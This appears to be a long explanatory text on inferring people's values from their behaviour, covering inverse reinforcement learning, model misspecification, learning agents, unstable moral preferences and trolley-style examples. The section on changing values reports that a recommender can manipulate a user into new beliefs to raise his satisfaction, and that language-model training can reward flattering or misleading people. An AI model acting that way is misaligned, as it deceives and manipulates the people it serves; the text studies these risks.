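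A sensible friend would give a longer explanation. She would say that he loves his brother, tends to underestimate how long a move will take, and agrees too readily when someone asks him in person. She would also have to specify how strong each tendency is, which his behaviour doesn't determine. If her explanation took 500 bits more than those in the table, a prior that halves with every extra bit would put odds of 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1 against it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their argument that a sensible account must be longer is informal. One of their reasons is that people have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one. But it is hard to see how an explanation that includes a realistic list of human biases could be shorter than one that leaves them out.

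Even a sensible explanation has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the father wants the reverse of everything and his planner reverses everything again. The two extra minus signs might add ten bits, which would favour the sensible explanation by about 1,000 to 1. However, which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and a language could just as easily have a short command for finding the lowest value as for finding the highest. The rational explanation in the table doesn't have even this advantage over its opposite, because swapping "highest" for "lowest" adds no length.

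The theorem resembles the complaint that priors in Bayesian psychology are too flexible, because an observer who is free to choose the planner can attribute any values to a person. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

### What psychology can supply

Nobody believes that Mina's father is perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people's judgements too, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. An observer could adopt the same assumptions, such as that people usually do what serves their goals, or that they mean what they say when they have no reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative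 assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough to infer people's values.

Psychologists can add detail to models of human behaviour. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) report that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model to plug into their systems, and that they have to answer that none exists. But they describe progress in predicting choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition with data on 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists predicted people's choices better than standard machine learning did. Researchers later collected choices for more than 10,000 pairs, and an unconstrained neural network trained on this larger dataset predicted choices better than every existing theory. A model that combined the classic theories did equally well and needed far less data.

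Researchers can predict a person's choices without knowing what she values. Suppose a woman pays £3 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of £1,000. In expected utility theory, where the value of a gamble is Σ *pu*(*x*), £1,000 must be worth at least 1,000 times as much to her as £3. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, the value is Σ π(*p*)*u*(*x*), where π distorts the probabilities. She might then value money in proportion to its amount and treat one in a thousand as if it were three in a thousand. With enough different gambles, researchers can estimate both *u* and π. But her choices don't show whether π is part of what she wants or a mistake that a good adviser would correct, so researchers have to decide that separately.

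In this case most people would call it a mistake, because they assume she buys tickets to get money. Psychologists usually identify biases this way, by comparing what people do with a goal that nobody disputes. This is much harder when the goal is what the observer wants to find out. If someone turns down £5 to give a stranger five electric shocks, observers have no agreed goal by which to judge whether the refusal is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

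Psychology therefore provides excellent reasons to reject the theorem's extreme cases, in which the father is perverse or has no goals. It is much less useful for determining how far a particular choice reflects a person's values and how far it reflects a bias, and real observers are likely to make errors of this kind.

### How much a wrong model costs

Some wrong assumptions about how people choose do little harm to inferences about their values. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes noisily rational choice. If the person is noisily rational with a different β, the observer still ranks every possible policy (a complete plan for what to do in each state) correctly, because β only changes the scale of the rewards. If the person takes the best act most often in every state, and every other act sometimes, the observer may get the full ranking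 wrong but will still identify the best policy. In contrast, inference that assumes people always choose the best act fails if that assumption is wrong in any way.

The graduate student does not meet even the generous condition, because the schedule he chooses most often is not the best one. The guarantee about β covers only a person with a single β, so an observer could infer a wrong ranking for someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home.

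Errors about the discount rate or about consequences can distort the inferred values much more. Suppose Mina's father can lend his brother £990 and get £1,000 back in a year. He values money a year from now at 0.99 of money today, so the loan costs him nothing, but he dislikes lending to his brother by the equivalent of £5. The loan is therefore worth −5 to him overall. An observer who knows this total from his choices, but thinks his rate is 0.98, will calculate that the money alone is worth −990 + 980 = −10. To explain the total of −5, the observer must conclude that the father likes lending to his brother, by £5. With a loan ten times as large, the same error would make the observer overestimate the father's pleasure by £100. However close the two rates are, a large enough loan will make the observer mistake the father's dislike for liking.

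Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the observer is wrong by any amount about either the discount rate or what actions lead to, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are largely unrelated. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get the rate exactly right.

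Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be as damaging. If β is 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who underestimates the first figure by half a percentage point will get the preference backwards, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. The error matters even when the preference is faint, because a machine that maximises the inferred reward will pick B every time. Large rewards that nearly cancel, as in the loan, can produce the same near-indifference.

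These theorems show what an observer cannot rule out, not what usually happens. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied both in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first proved a pessimistic theorem for settings where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model, and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed, but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. They constructed such a person by making her unusually inclined towards the exact actions in the data but not towards nearly identical ones. They reasonably think that few people are like this.

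Hong and colleagues then proved that, under an extra condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. The condition means roughly that if raising a reward has made an act less attractive, raising it further will not make the act attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. They found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but they expect the condition to hold for many natural biases.

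An error that is guaranteed to shrink in proportion may still be large. For a person with wrong beliefs about consequences, their formula bounds the gap between the real and assumed behaviour by 2*nM*/(1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs, where *n* is the number of acts and *M* the largest reward. With five acts, a largest reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. Real errors may be far below the bound, which is why the experiments matter.

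In one set of experiments, simulated agents crossed small grids with lava on some squares and a 30 per cent chance of slipping. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In another set, agents landed a spacecraft in a video game while misjudging its engines, or before they had finished learning to fly it. The observer assumed the agents were near-perfect and had to infer one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. The error in the inferred number grew steadily with the agents' bias.

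Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single program to imitate all ten players, then gave the observer a series of models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The observer located the landing pad more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation. The error had to be small once the model was exactly right, so the informative result is that the error fell smoothly before that point.

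Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and leave log-concavity largely unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between reward functions, because a tiny reward function and its exact opposite are close together by that measure. The two sets of results are compatible, because when only one number in the reward is unknown, there is little room for large rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could solve the observer's problem, provided that the true one is still among them. That is easy to ensure for a landing pad, but for a person's moral values the observer would first have to know a good deal about what those values could be.

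### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn how a person plans. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar situations. They added one of two assumptions, either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of these situations, or that the person is close to rational. In the second version, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

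They tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were 12 kinds of agent, including short-sighted ones, overconfident ones, and ones that gave in to nearby temptations, each with and without random noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function. The method in the last row started with no assumption about rationality.

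| Observer's method | All 12 kinds of agent | Perfect agent | Noisily rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assumes noisily rational choice | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learns the bias, with some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learns the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learns the bias, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the observer collected 98 per cent of the reward for the perfect agent, against 87 to 89 per cent for the methods that learned. They concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from learning. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so that loss may well be smaller now.

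Better networks would not help the method in the last row, because its failure has a different cause. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted what agents would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the perfect agent, the method without a starting assumption predicted 72 per cent of acts correctly, while the one that initially assumed a perfect planner predicted 64 per cent. The method that predicted better had learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Someone inferring real people's values could make the same mistake without noticing, because he can check his predictions against what they do but has no list of their true rewards.

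Shah and colleagues consider their assumption that people plan the same way across tasks a strong one, because people may use different shortcuts for different problems. The version of their method that uses known rewards also needs situations where it is clear what the person wants. Games played for money could provide these. But to use the results to infer moral values, a researcher would have to assume that people make the same mistakes when deciding whether to help a neighbour in need as when playing for a prize.

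## Inferring the values of someone who is still learning

Mina, now six, tells her cousin his drawing is bad, which hurts him. She tells a friend the same about another drawing and hurts her too. When a third child shows her a bad drawing, Mina says it is lovely. An observer wants to know whether she values honesty or wants to avoid hurting people.

If she values honesty, telling the truth gives her 0.5 more utility than lying. If she wants to avoid hurt, each hurt lowers her utility by 1 and nothing else affects it. The observer starts at even odds between the two values and uses the noisily rational formula with a β of 4. The truth about a bad drawing hurts three times in four. A white lie hurts half the time, because children often see through it.

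An honest Mina tells the truth with a probability of 0.88 each time, whatever she knows about hurt. The probability of two truths and a lie is then 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.0925. For a Mina who wants to avoid hurt, the calculation depends on what she knew at the time, and the observer could make three different assumptions about that:

- She always knew the risks. The truth is worth −0.75 to her and a lie −0.5, so she tells the truth with a probability of 0.27.
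- She knew about lies but had no idea how often the truth hurts, and she learns by Bayes' rule from a uniform prior. Her estimate for the truth starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 and then 3/4.
- She stores a value for each act, starting at −0.5 for both, and corrects it by half the prediction error. The value of telling the truth falls to −0.75 and then −0.875.

| Assumption about a Mina who wants to avoid hurt | First truth | Second truth | White lie | All three | Posterior for "avoid hurt" |
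|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always knew the risks | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0529 | 0.36 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.1240 | 0.57 |
| Learns by stored values | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.1099 | 0.54 |

The posterior is the figure for all three choices divided by the sum of that figure and 0.0925. An observer who ignores learning concludes that Mina probably values honesty, because he thinks that when she hurt two children, she knew she probably would. An observer who allows for learning thinks it more likely that she doesn't value honesty.

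In this case, it hardly matters which kind of learner Mina is. It would matter more if, before the third drawing, someone told her that the first two children had been upset about something else. If she were Bayesian, her estimate would return to 1/2, and she would lie only half the time if she wanted to avoid hurt. An observer who assumed she was Bayesian and saw her lie would put the probability of "avoid hurt" at 0.48. An observer who assumed stored values would still put it at 0.54, because the news would not change a stored value.

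With more evidence, ignoring learning causes less error. After one more white lie, the observer who thinks she always knew the risks is at 0.78, and the one who assumes Bayesian learning is at 0.89.

### What a learner reveals

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) is an early systematic test of how much learning matters. Its algorithm simulates a learner for each candidate reward function. For each piece of the person's behaviour, it calculates how likely each learner would be to behave the same way, and updates the probabilities of the reward functions by Bayes' rule. It then works out what rewards the person's experience would have brought under each reward function, and the corresponding learner learns from them before the next piece of behaviour.

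A learner's choices can reveal preferences that an expert's do not. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, a person has two options, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but the fruits are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the options are equivalent and an expert has no reason to prefer either, so her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. Suppose instead that a learner starts by valuing both options at 0, moves an option's value halfway towards the value of each outcome it produces, and has a β of 4. Her first choice produces an apple. If she values apples at 1 and bananas at 0, she will repeat that choice with a probability of 0.88. If she likes only bananas, the probability is 0.5. Whether she repeats her choice is therefore evidence about her tastes, even though the choice had no effect on which fruit she got.

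The same holds for rewards that cancel out for someone who knows the house, like the −0.9 and +1 on the stairs. A child who learns step by step feels the −0.9 before she has learned that the stairs lead to something good, so she will avoid them for a while. Giles and Chan built an environment with four reward functions that all produce the same expert behaviour. Watching an expert did not help the observer tell the four apart, but 500 demonstrations by a fairly consistent learner identified the right one almost with certainty.

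The main test used a grid of 25 squares, with a hole and two squares that carried rewards. Each reward could take any of five values, which gave 25 hypotheses with equal prior probability. A learner could reveal more about the rewards than an expert when choices were noisy (a β of 2), but the expert revealed more when choices were more consistent (a β of 10). In a further set of random environments, each demonstration by a learner was less informative than one by an expert. The learner's whole series was still more informative, because it showed reactions to many different experiences, while the expert faced the same decision each time.

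Observers gained this information only if they allowed for learning. An observer who mistook a learner for an expert assigned the true reward function a probability of barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them, but people cannot rehearse their moral lives in this way.

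Smaller mistakes about learning did less harm. Giles and Chan varied a number λ, between 0 and 1, which measures how much a learner relies on everything that followed an act instead of on her existing estimate of the next step. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent, five times the prior. But the observer also knew the learner's β and starting values, and all the learners were simulated reinforcement learners, so the result may not hold for an observer who mistakes a reinforcement learner for a Bayesian.

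### Learning from someone's improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob may be able to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves, and end up playing better than she does.

Their method compares the learner's policy before an improvement, π₁, with her policy afterwards, π₂. It assumes that she judges each act by how well things would go if she carried on in her old way afterwards, and then makes a noisily rational choice. A reward function that explains the improvement is

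*r*(*s*, *a*) = α ln π₂(*a* | *s*) + αγ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*D*(*s*′)

Here α is 1/β, and *D*(*s*′) measures how much her behaviour in the next state has changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π₂ from π₁). The first term gives more reward to acts that she now prefers. The second adds reward for acts that lead to situations she used to handle badly, because those acts looked worse to her than they were. The result is unique except for rewards that cancel, like those on the stairs.

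In a small grid, a simulated learner improved from a random policy, which scored −19.7, to one that scored 0.72. From this one step, an observer that knew both policies exactly recovered a reward function whose best policy scored 5.68, the maximum. In a harder version, where the observer saw only samples of behaviour, it outscored three of the four kinds of learner, but did not outscore the one that used Q-learning.

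Jacq and colleagues also ran tests with simulated robots. The observer did better than the learner on three tasks, but on the fourth, which used a hopping robot, it ended up worse than the learner had been at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often in early training that the observer inferred that falling was rewarding. Someone observing children could similarly mistake their early misdeeds for evidence of what they value.

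The method relies on later behaviour being better by the learner's own standards. If Mina tells more lies each year, the observer will conclude that lying serves her aims. That is correct if her aims have stayed the same and she is getting better at pursuing them, but not if she has picked up new aims from her friends.

Other methods assume more about how the learner improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that she always adjusts her policy in the direction that increases her reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that the observer knows her learning rate. Nobody knows Mina's learning rate, and in Siegel and colleagues' experiments people's learning rates fell as they became more certain.

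### Helping someone who does not yet know what she likes

People can also be unsure what they themselves enjoy or care about. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who repeatedly asks for one of several options without knowing how rewarding each will be. A robot sees her request and decides which option she gets, but only she experiences the reward.

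The researchers simulated five kinds of learner choosing among four options, each of which either succeeded or failed on each try. For three of the five, an observer that assumed the learner already knew the best option had a worse estimate of the rewards after seeing five choices than before seeing any. A robot that made the same assumption did more harm than good to four of the five.

The harm can be self-reinforcing. Suppose Mina always asks for whatever has worked best so far, and a robot gives her whatever she has asked for most often. If the best option happens to disappoint her the first time, she will ask for another, the robot will keep supplying that one, and neither will discover the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck forever. A robot that allowed for learning first made sure the person had tried every option, then watched what she chose. This is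 sensible for films or desk arrangements, but few parents would want a program to have their child betray someone to learn how she feels about it.

A poor learner is sometimes easier to help than a good one. A person who repeats an option after each success and switches after each failure does badly on her own, because she abandons good options too readily. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last option succeeded. With a robot that understood her strategy, she lost 3.5 points over 50 rounds compared with always having the best option, nearly as good as the 3.2 lost by the best learner without help.

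These simulations also show that a robot can do harm when it mistakes a non-Bayesian learner for a Bayesian one. One kind of learner usually chose the option with the best average so far. A robot trained to help her raised her reward by 2.13 points, but a robot trained on a Bayesian learner, who chose each option in proportion to the probability that it was best, lowered it by 2.18. The opposite mistake was less serious. The Bayesian learner gained 0.33 points from the robot trained on the other learner, compared with 0.60 from the robot trained on her. The two learners also explored in different ways, which may explain more of the harm than whether they used Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues, who tested only simulated learners, conclude that researchers need to find out which strategies people use.

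### When perfect choices hide values

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can and cannot learn in two general cases. In the first, they assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her best act simply by predicting that she prefers whatever she did last, but he cannot in general find out how much she prefers it.

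The proof uses a learner who does the same thing every time. If Mina always tells the truth, she may care a great deal about honesty, or she may be indifferent between truth and lies. She has no regret in either case, so no method of inferring her values from this behaviour can be right in both cases. An observer could not tell from it whether she would still tell the truth if that meant losing a friend.

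In the second case, the learner makes noisily rational choices from estimates that converge on the true rewards. Because she sometimes chooses inferior options, the observer can infer how much worse she thinks they are. The observer estimates the difference in value between two acts as the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. If Mina ends up telling the truth 88 per cent of the time and β is 4, honesty is worth ln(0.88/0.12)/4, or 0.5, more to her than lying. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the learner learns fast enough and keeps trying every act often enough.

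The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and the learner eventually estimates the rewards correctly. People may not behave like either of the learners these researchers model. They can settle on false beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that their noisily rational learner does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

### When the values change too

All these methods assume that the learner's reward function stays the same while her knowledge changes. But Mina may have valued honesty until she saw the second child's face, and only then started to care about hurt. The probability of her three choices would then be 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.73, or 0.57, more than four times as high as if she had always wanted to avoid hurt and had been learning by Bayes' rule.

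A change of values fits so well because the observer can place it exactly where her behaviour changed. He therefore needs a prior for how often such changes happen. If he gives a change a prior probability of 10 per cent and splits the rest equally between the two fixed values, his posteriors are 37 per cent for a change, 36 per cent for always wanting to avoid hurt and 27 per cent for always wanting to be honest. An observer who thought that values could change before every choice could explain anything she did, as could a psychologist who was free to choose any prior.

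One way to separate learning about consequences from a change in values is to tell people all the relevant facts at the start. If their choices still change, they can't have been learning about consequences. But the new choices may not reflect a lasting change in values, because people's answers may vary for other reasons.

### Different answers on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw facts such as how many years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order. Participants never found out what happened to the patients, so unlike those in Maier and colleagues'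 experiments, they had no outcomes to learn from.

The second of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues analysed answers from 52 people. They departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial questions, and 1 per cent of the time or less on three questions where nearly everyone agreed. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six questions. Across both studies, the researchers put instability on controversial questions at about 10 to 18 per cent. They also cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their judgement.

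Carelessness does not seem to explain these changes. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question. People also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal according to the importance they gave each fact, which was estimated from all their choices. The noisily rational model predicts this for someone whose values are fixed but who finds the choice difficult.

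The researchers think another of their results points to deeper change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. Predictions for two different people agreed on 73 per cent, so people resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. For a simulated person who always followed one rule, the figure was 89 per cent. But the simulated person's choices had no noise. A person with fixed values and some noise would also score below 89 per cent, so the gap between 80 and 89 per cent does not show that anyone's values changed. A better comparison would use a simulated person as noisy as the participants.

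Asking a difficult question only once is risky, whatever causes the answers to vary. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, a single answer misrepresents her 14 per cent of the time. Asking on three separate days and taking the majority reduces this to about 5 per cent, if her lapses are independent. To save time, some programs choose each question based on earlier answers, a method called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that whether this works depends on how variable a person's preferences and answers are. Such programs tend to ask about close calls, where answers are least stable.

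### Programs that change the values they serve

A program that acts according to someone's values may also change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a state that determines how she evaluates what happens. This state can change over time, and the program's actions can affect it. Which policy is best may depend on which state is used to evaluate it.

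In one of their examples, a program can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each new one raises it by 100. A program that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it has at least three chances to show him something. A program that serves his original values avoids this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when it first learns his values, it will keep him one and convert him back if he loses interest.

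Serving someone's original values can also make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A program that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count:

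| Whose values count | Reason in favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | She is the one living through it | Rewards the program for making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Lets the program shape her final values as it likes |
| Hers at the start | The program gains nothing directly from changing her mind | Can trap her in old values or make her later self miserable |
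| Those she would have developed without the program | Leaves room for her to change | Rules out helping her to develop better ones, and may still influence her |
| Hers at each moment, if the program leaves their development unchanged | Prevents influence altogether | May leave the program little to do |
| Hers now, ignoring the future | The program does not plan to change her | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the program less useful |
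| One privileged set, such as those she would have without biases | Works well if the choice is right | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change her |
| All those she could come to have, if each prefers the result to having no program | Avoids results that any of her possible selves would regret | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models comes closest to the second answer, because people judge a reply after reading it. This gives a model an incentive to flatter or mislead people into approving. They doubt that any of the eight answers is right everywhere. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would then approve of the influence. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other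 acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the observer knows whether the person has learned something or has come to value something new. Carroll and colleagues' framework does not separate the two, because it includes a person's beliefs and emotions in her state along with her preferences. If Mina always wanted to avoid hurting people and has only discovered that the truth hurts, her later self is better at getting what her earlier self wanted. A Bayesian has a general reason to defer to her later self in such cases, because she expects to choose at least as well with more evidence as with less. If Bob wanted to know the truth all along and the conspiracy theories are false, his later self is misinformed by his own standards, and a program designed to serve his values would not count his new enthusiasm in the theories' favour.

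This reason for deferring assumes that the person will interpret her evidence correctly, which Bob may not do if a program selects his evidence for him. Evidence may also partly explain Derek's case, if he was mistaken about what a poet's life is like. But he had said that he wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, so his later unhappiness is not evidence that should have changed his mind. Similarly, a child who takes on new values because she has grown fond of someone may know nothing that would have persuaded her earlier self. An observer who prefers her later values then needs some reason other than her being better informed.

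## Inferring values when several mechanisms drive behaviour

Even when a person's knowledge and values stay the same, several mechanisms may lie behind a single act. Imagine that Mina, now grown up, finds herself in Footbridge. She refuses to push the large man into the trolley's path, and the five workers die. An observer could explain this in at least four ways:

- She has a stored aversion to shoving people, from a lifetime in which shoves ended badly.
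- She accepts a rule against killing one person as a means of saving others.
- She believes the plan will fail, because the trolley will hit the man and carry on.
- She is afraid that people will blame her.

Any of the four causes could explain the refusal, but they would lead to different choices in other cases. In the table, we assume that only one cause is at work and that Mina otherwise wants to save as many people as possible.

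| New case | Aversion | Rule | Doubt | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a film, she has to push a stunt performer onto a mat | Reluctant | Pushes | Pushes | Pushes |
| A lever would drop the man through a trapdoor onto the track | Pulls it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The man is certain to stop the trolley | Refuses | Refuses | Pushes | Refuses |
| Nobody will ever find out what she did | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pushes |

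The film scene is a harmless version of the act, like the pretend violence in Cushman's experiments. An observer could present the other cases to Mina only as stories, and she may not believe their premises. If he tells her that the man is certain to stop the trolley, he should also ask how likely she thinks that is.

He could also ask Mina why she refused. Her answer is good evidence about whether she doubted the plan, since she probably knows what she believed. It is weaker evidence about the other causes. Someone who fears blame has a motive to cite a rule instead, and someone who acted from aversion may not know why she refused and may think of a rule only afterwards. The observer should trust a stated rule more if she states it before she has to choose and then follows it when the method is a lever.

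### When causes combine

Mina may have more than one reason to refuse. Let each life be worth 1 to her, and let *p* be the probability, in her opinion, that the man will stop the trolley. Pushing him is then worth

5*p* − 1 − *A* − *R* − *B*

where *A* is the strength of her aversion, *R* the weight she gives the rule, and *B* the blame she expects. If *A*, *R* and *B* are all 0, she will refuse only if *p* is below 0.2.

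Now let *p* be 0.9, *R* be 0, and *A* and *B* each be 2.5. Pushing is worth −1.5, so she refuses. If she can use a lever instead, or if nobody is watching, acting is worth 1, so she acts. An observer who tested only the lever would attribute her refusal to aversion, and one who tested only secrecy would attribute it to fear.

If *A* and *B* are each 4, she refuses in both cases, and an observer who changes one thing at a time may conclude that she follows a rule. He will discover his mistake if he offers her a lever she can pull in secret, because she will pull it, since doing so is worth 3.5 to her.

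Varying the odds helps measure the size of Mina's objections. If she refuses when success is certain, the observer learns only that her objections outweigh four lives. If she refuses when the plan has a 60 per cent chance of working but pushes at 80 per cent, her objections are worth between two and three lives. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result about people who repeatedly make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. The more uncertain the decisions are, the more easily an observer can identify how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if the person's decisions are not optimal.

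However, Mina may have no exchange rate. If she refuses at any odds and for any number of workers, she treats the rule as a limit on what she may do, and no finite value of *R* describes her.

### Observers that allow for bias and habit

An observer who considered only the number of deaths would conclude from Mina's refusal that she values the man more than the five workers. To avoid such errors, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer that allows for false beliefs and temptation. In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes into it.

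They explain this by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café is worth 18. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. At the start, doughnuts are worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café is worth 18/6 = 3, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in for doughnuts.

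Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a route to the café that is one step longer and avoids the shop. At the start, this route is worth 18/7 ≈ 2.6, still slightly more than doughnuts.

The observer starts with a prior over what the person likes and believes, how impatient and erratic she is, and whether she foresees her own temptations, and it updates all of these together. In one test, someone ended up at a doughnut shop on two outings out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation, whereas counting her choices would suggest that she prefers doughnuts. The 50 human judges were about evenly split, with 54 per cent (±7 points) saying she prefers the café.

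Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the two routes. Judges who knew that the walker liked the café rated explanations involving temptation highest. Those who knew nothing about the walker more often suggested a preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer shop was open. The observer and these judges had the same three leading explanations.

Agreement with human judges is a limited test, because the judges may be wrong too. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the same route home two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take it, and after eight trips 86 per cent still did. But research with virtual mazes suggests that after nine repetitions, most people miss half of the new shortcuts. Many participants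 mentioned habit when they learned that the person had ignored the shortcut, so people do understand habits. But they seem to underestimate how strong habits are, and an observer that copied their judgements would make the same mistake.

Evans and colleagues' observer could represent Mina's doubts about the plan, and could treat blame as a consequence she wants to avoid. But it models people as always planning, however badly, so it could represent her aversion or her rule only as a dislike of the act itself, and could not tell the two apart.

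Psychologists often model habit and planning together by giving each act a value of

*w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × stored value

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the influence of planning. If pushing has a planned value of 3.5 for Mina and a stored value of −6, the total is −1.25 when *w* is 0.5, and she refuses. When *w* is 0.8, the total is 1.6 and she pushes, although neither value has changed. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on planning when they have to keep other things in mind. An observer could therefore suspect a stored aversion if Mina refuses when distracted but not when she has time to think. He would still need the lever test, because a simple rule may also be easier to apply when she is distracted.

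He could instead treat the four causes as competing hypotheses. Suppose he gives each a probability of 25 per cent and expects Mina to act as the table predicts 90 per cent of the time. Her original refusal leaves these probabilities unchanged. If she then refuses to act in secret, to pull the lever, and to push when success is certain, but happily pushes the stunt performer, the probability that the rule is the cause rises to 81 per cent. This result is reliable only if the list of causes is complete, and this list leaves out combinations of causes.

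### Building people's reasoning into the model

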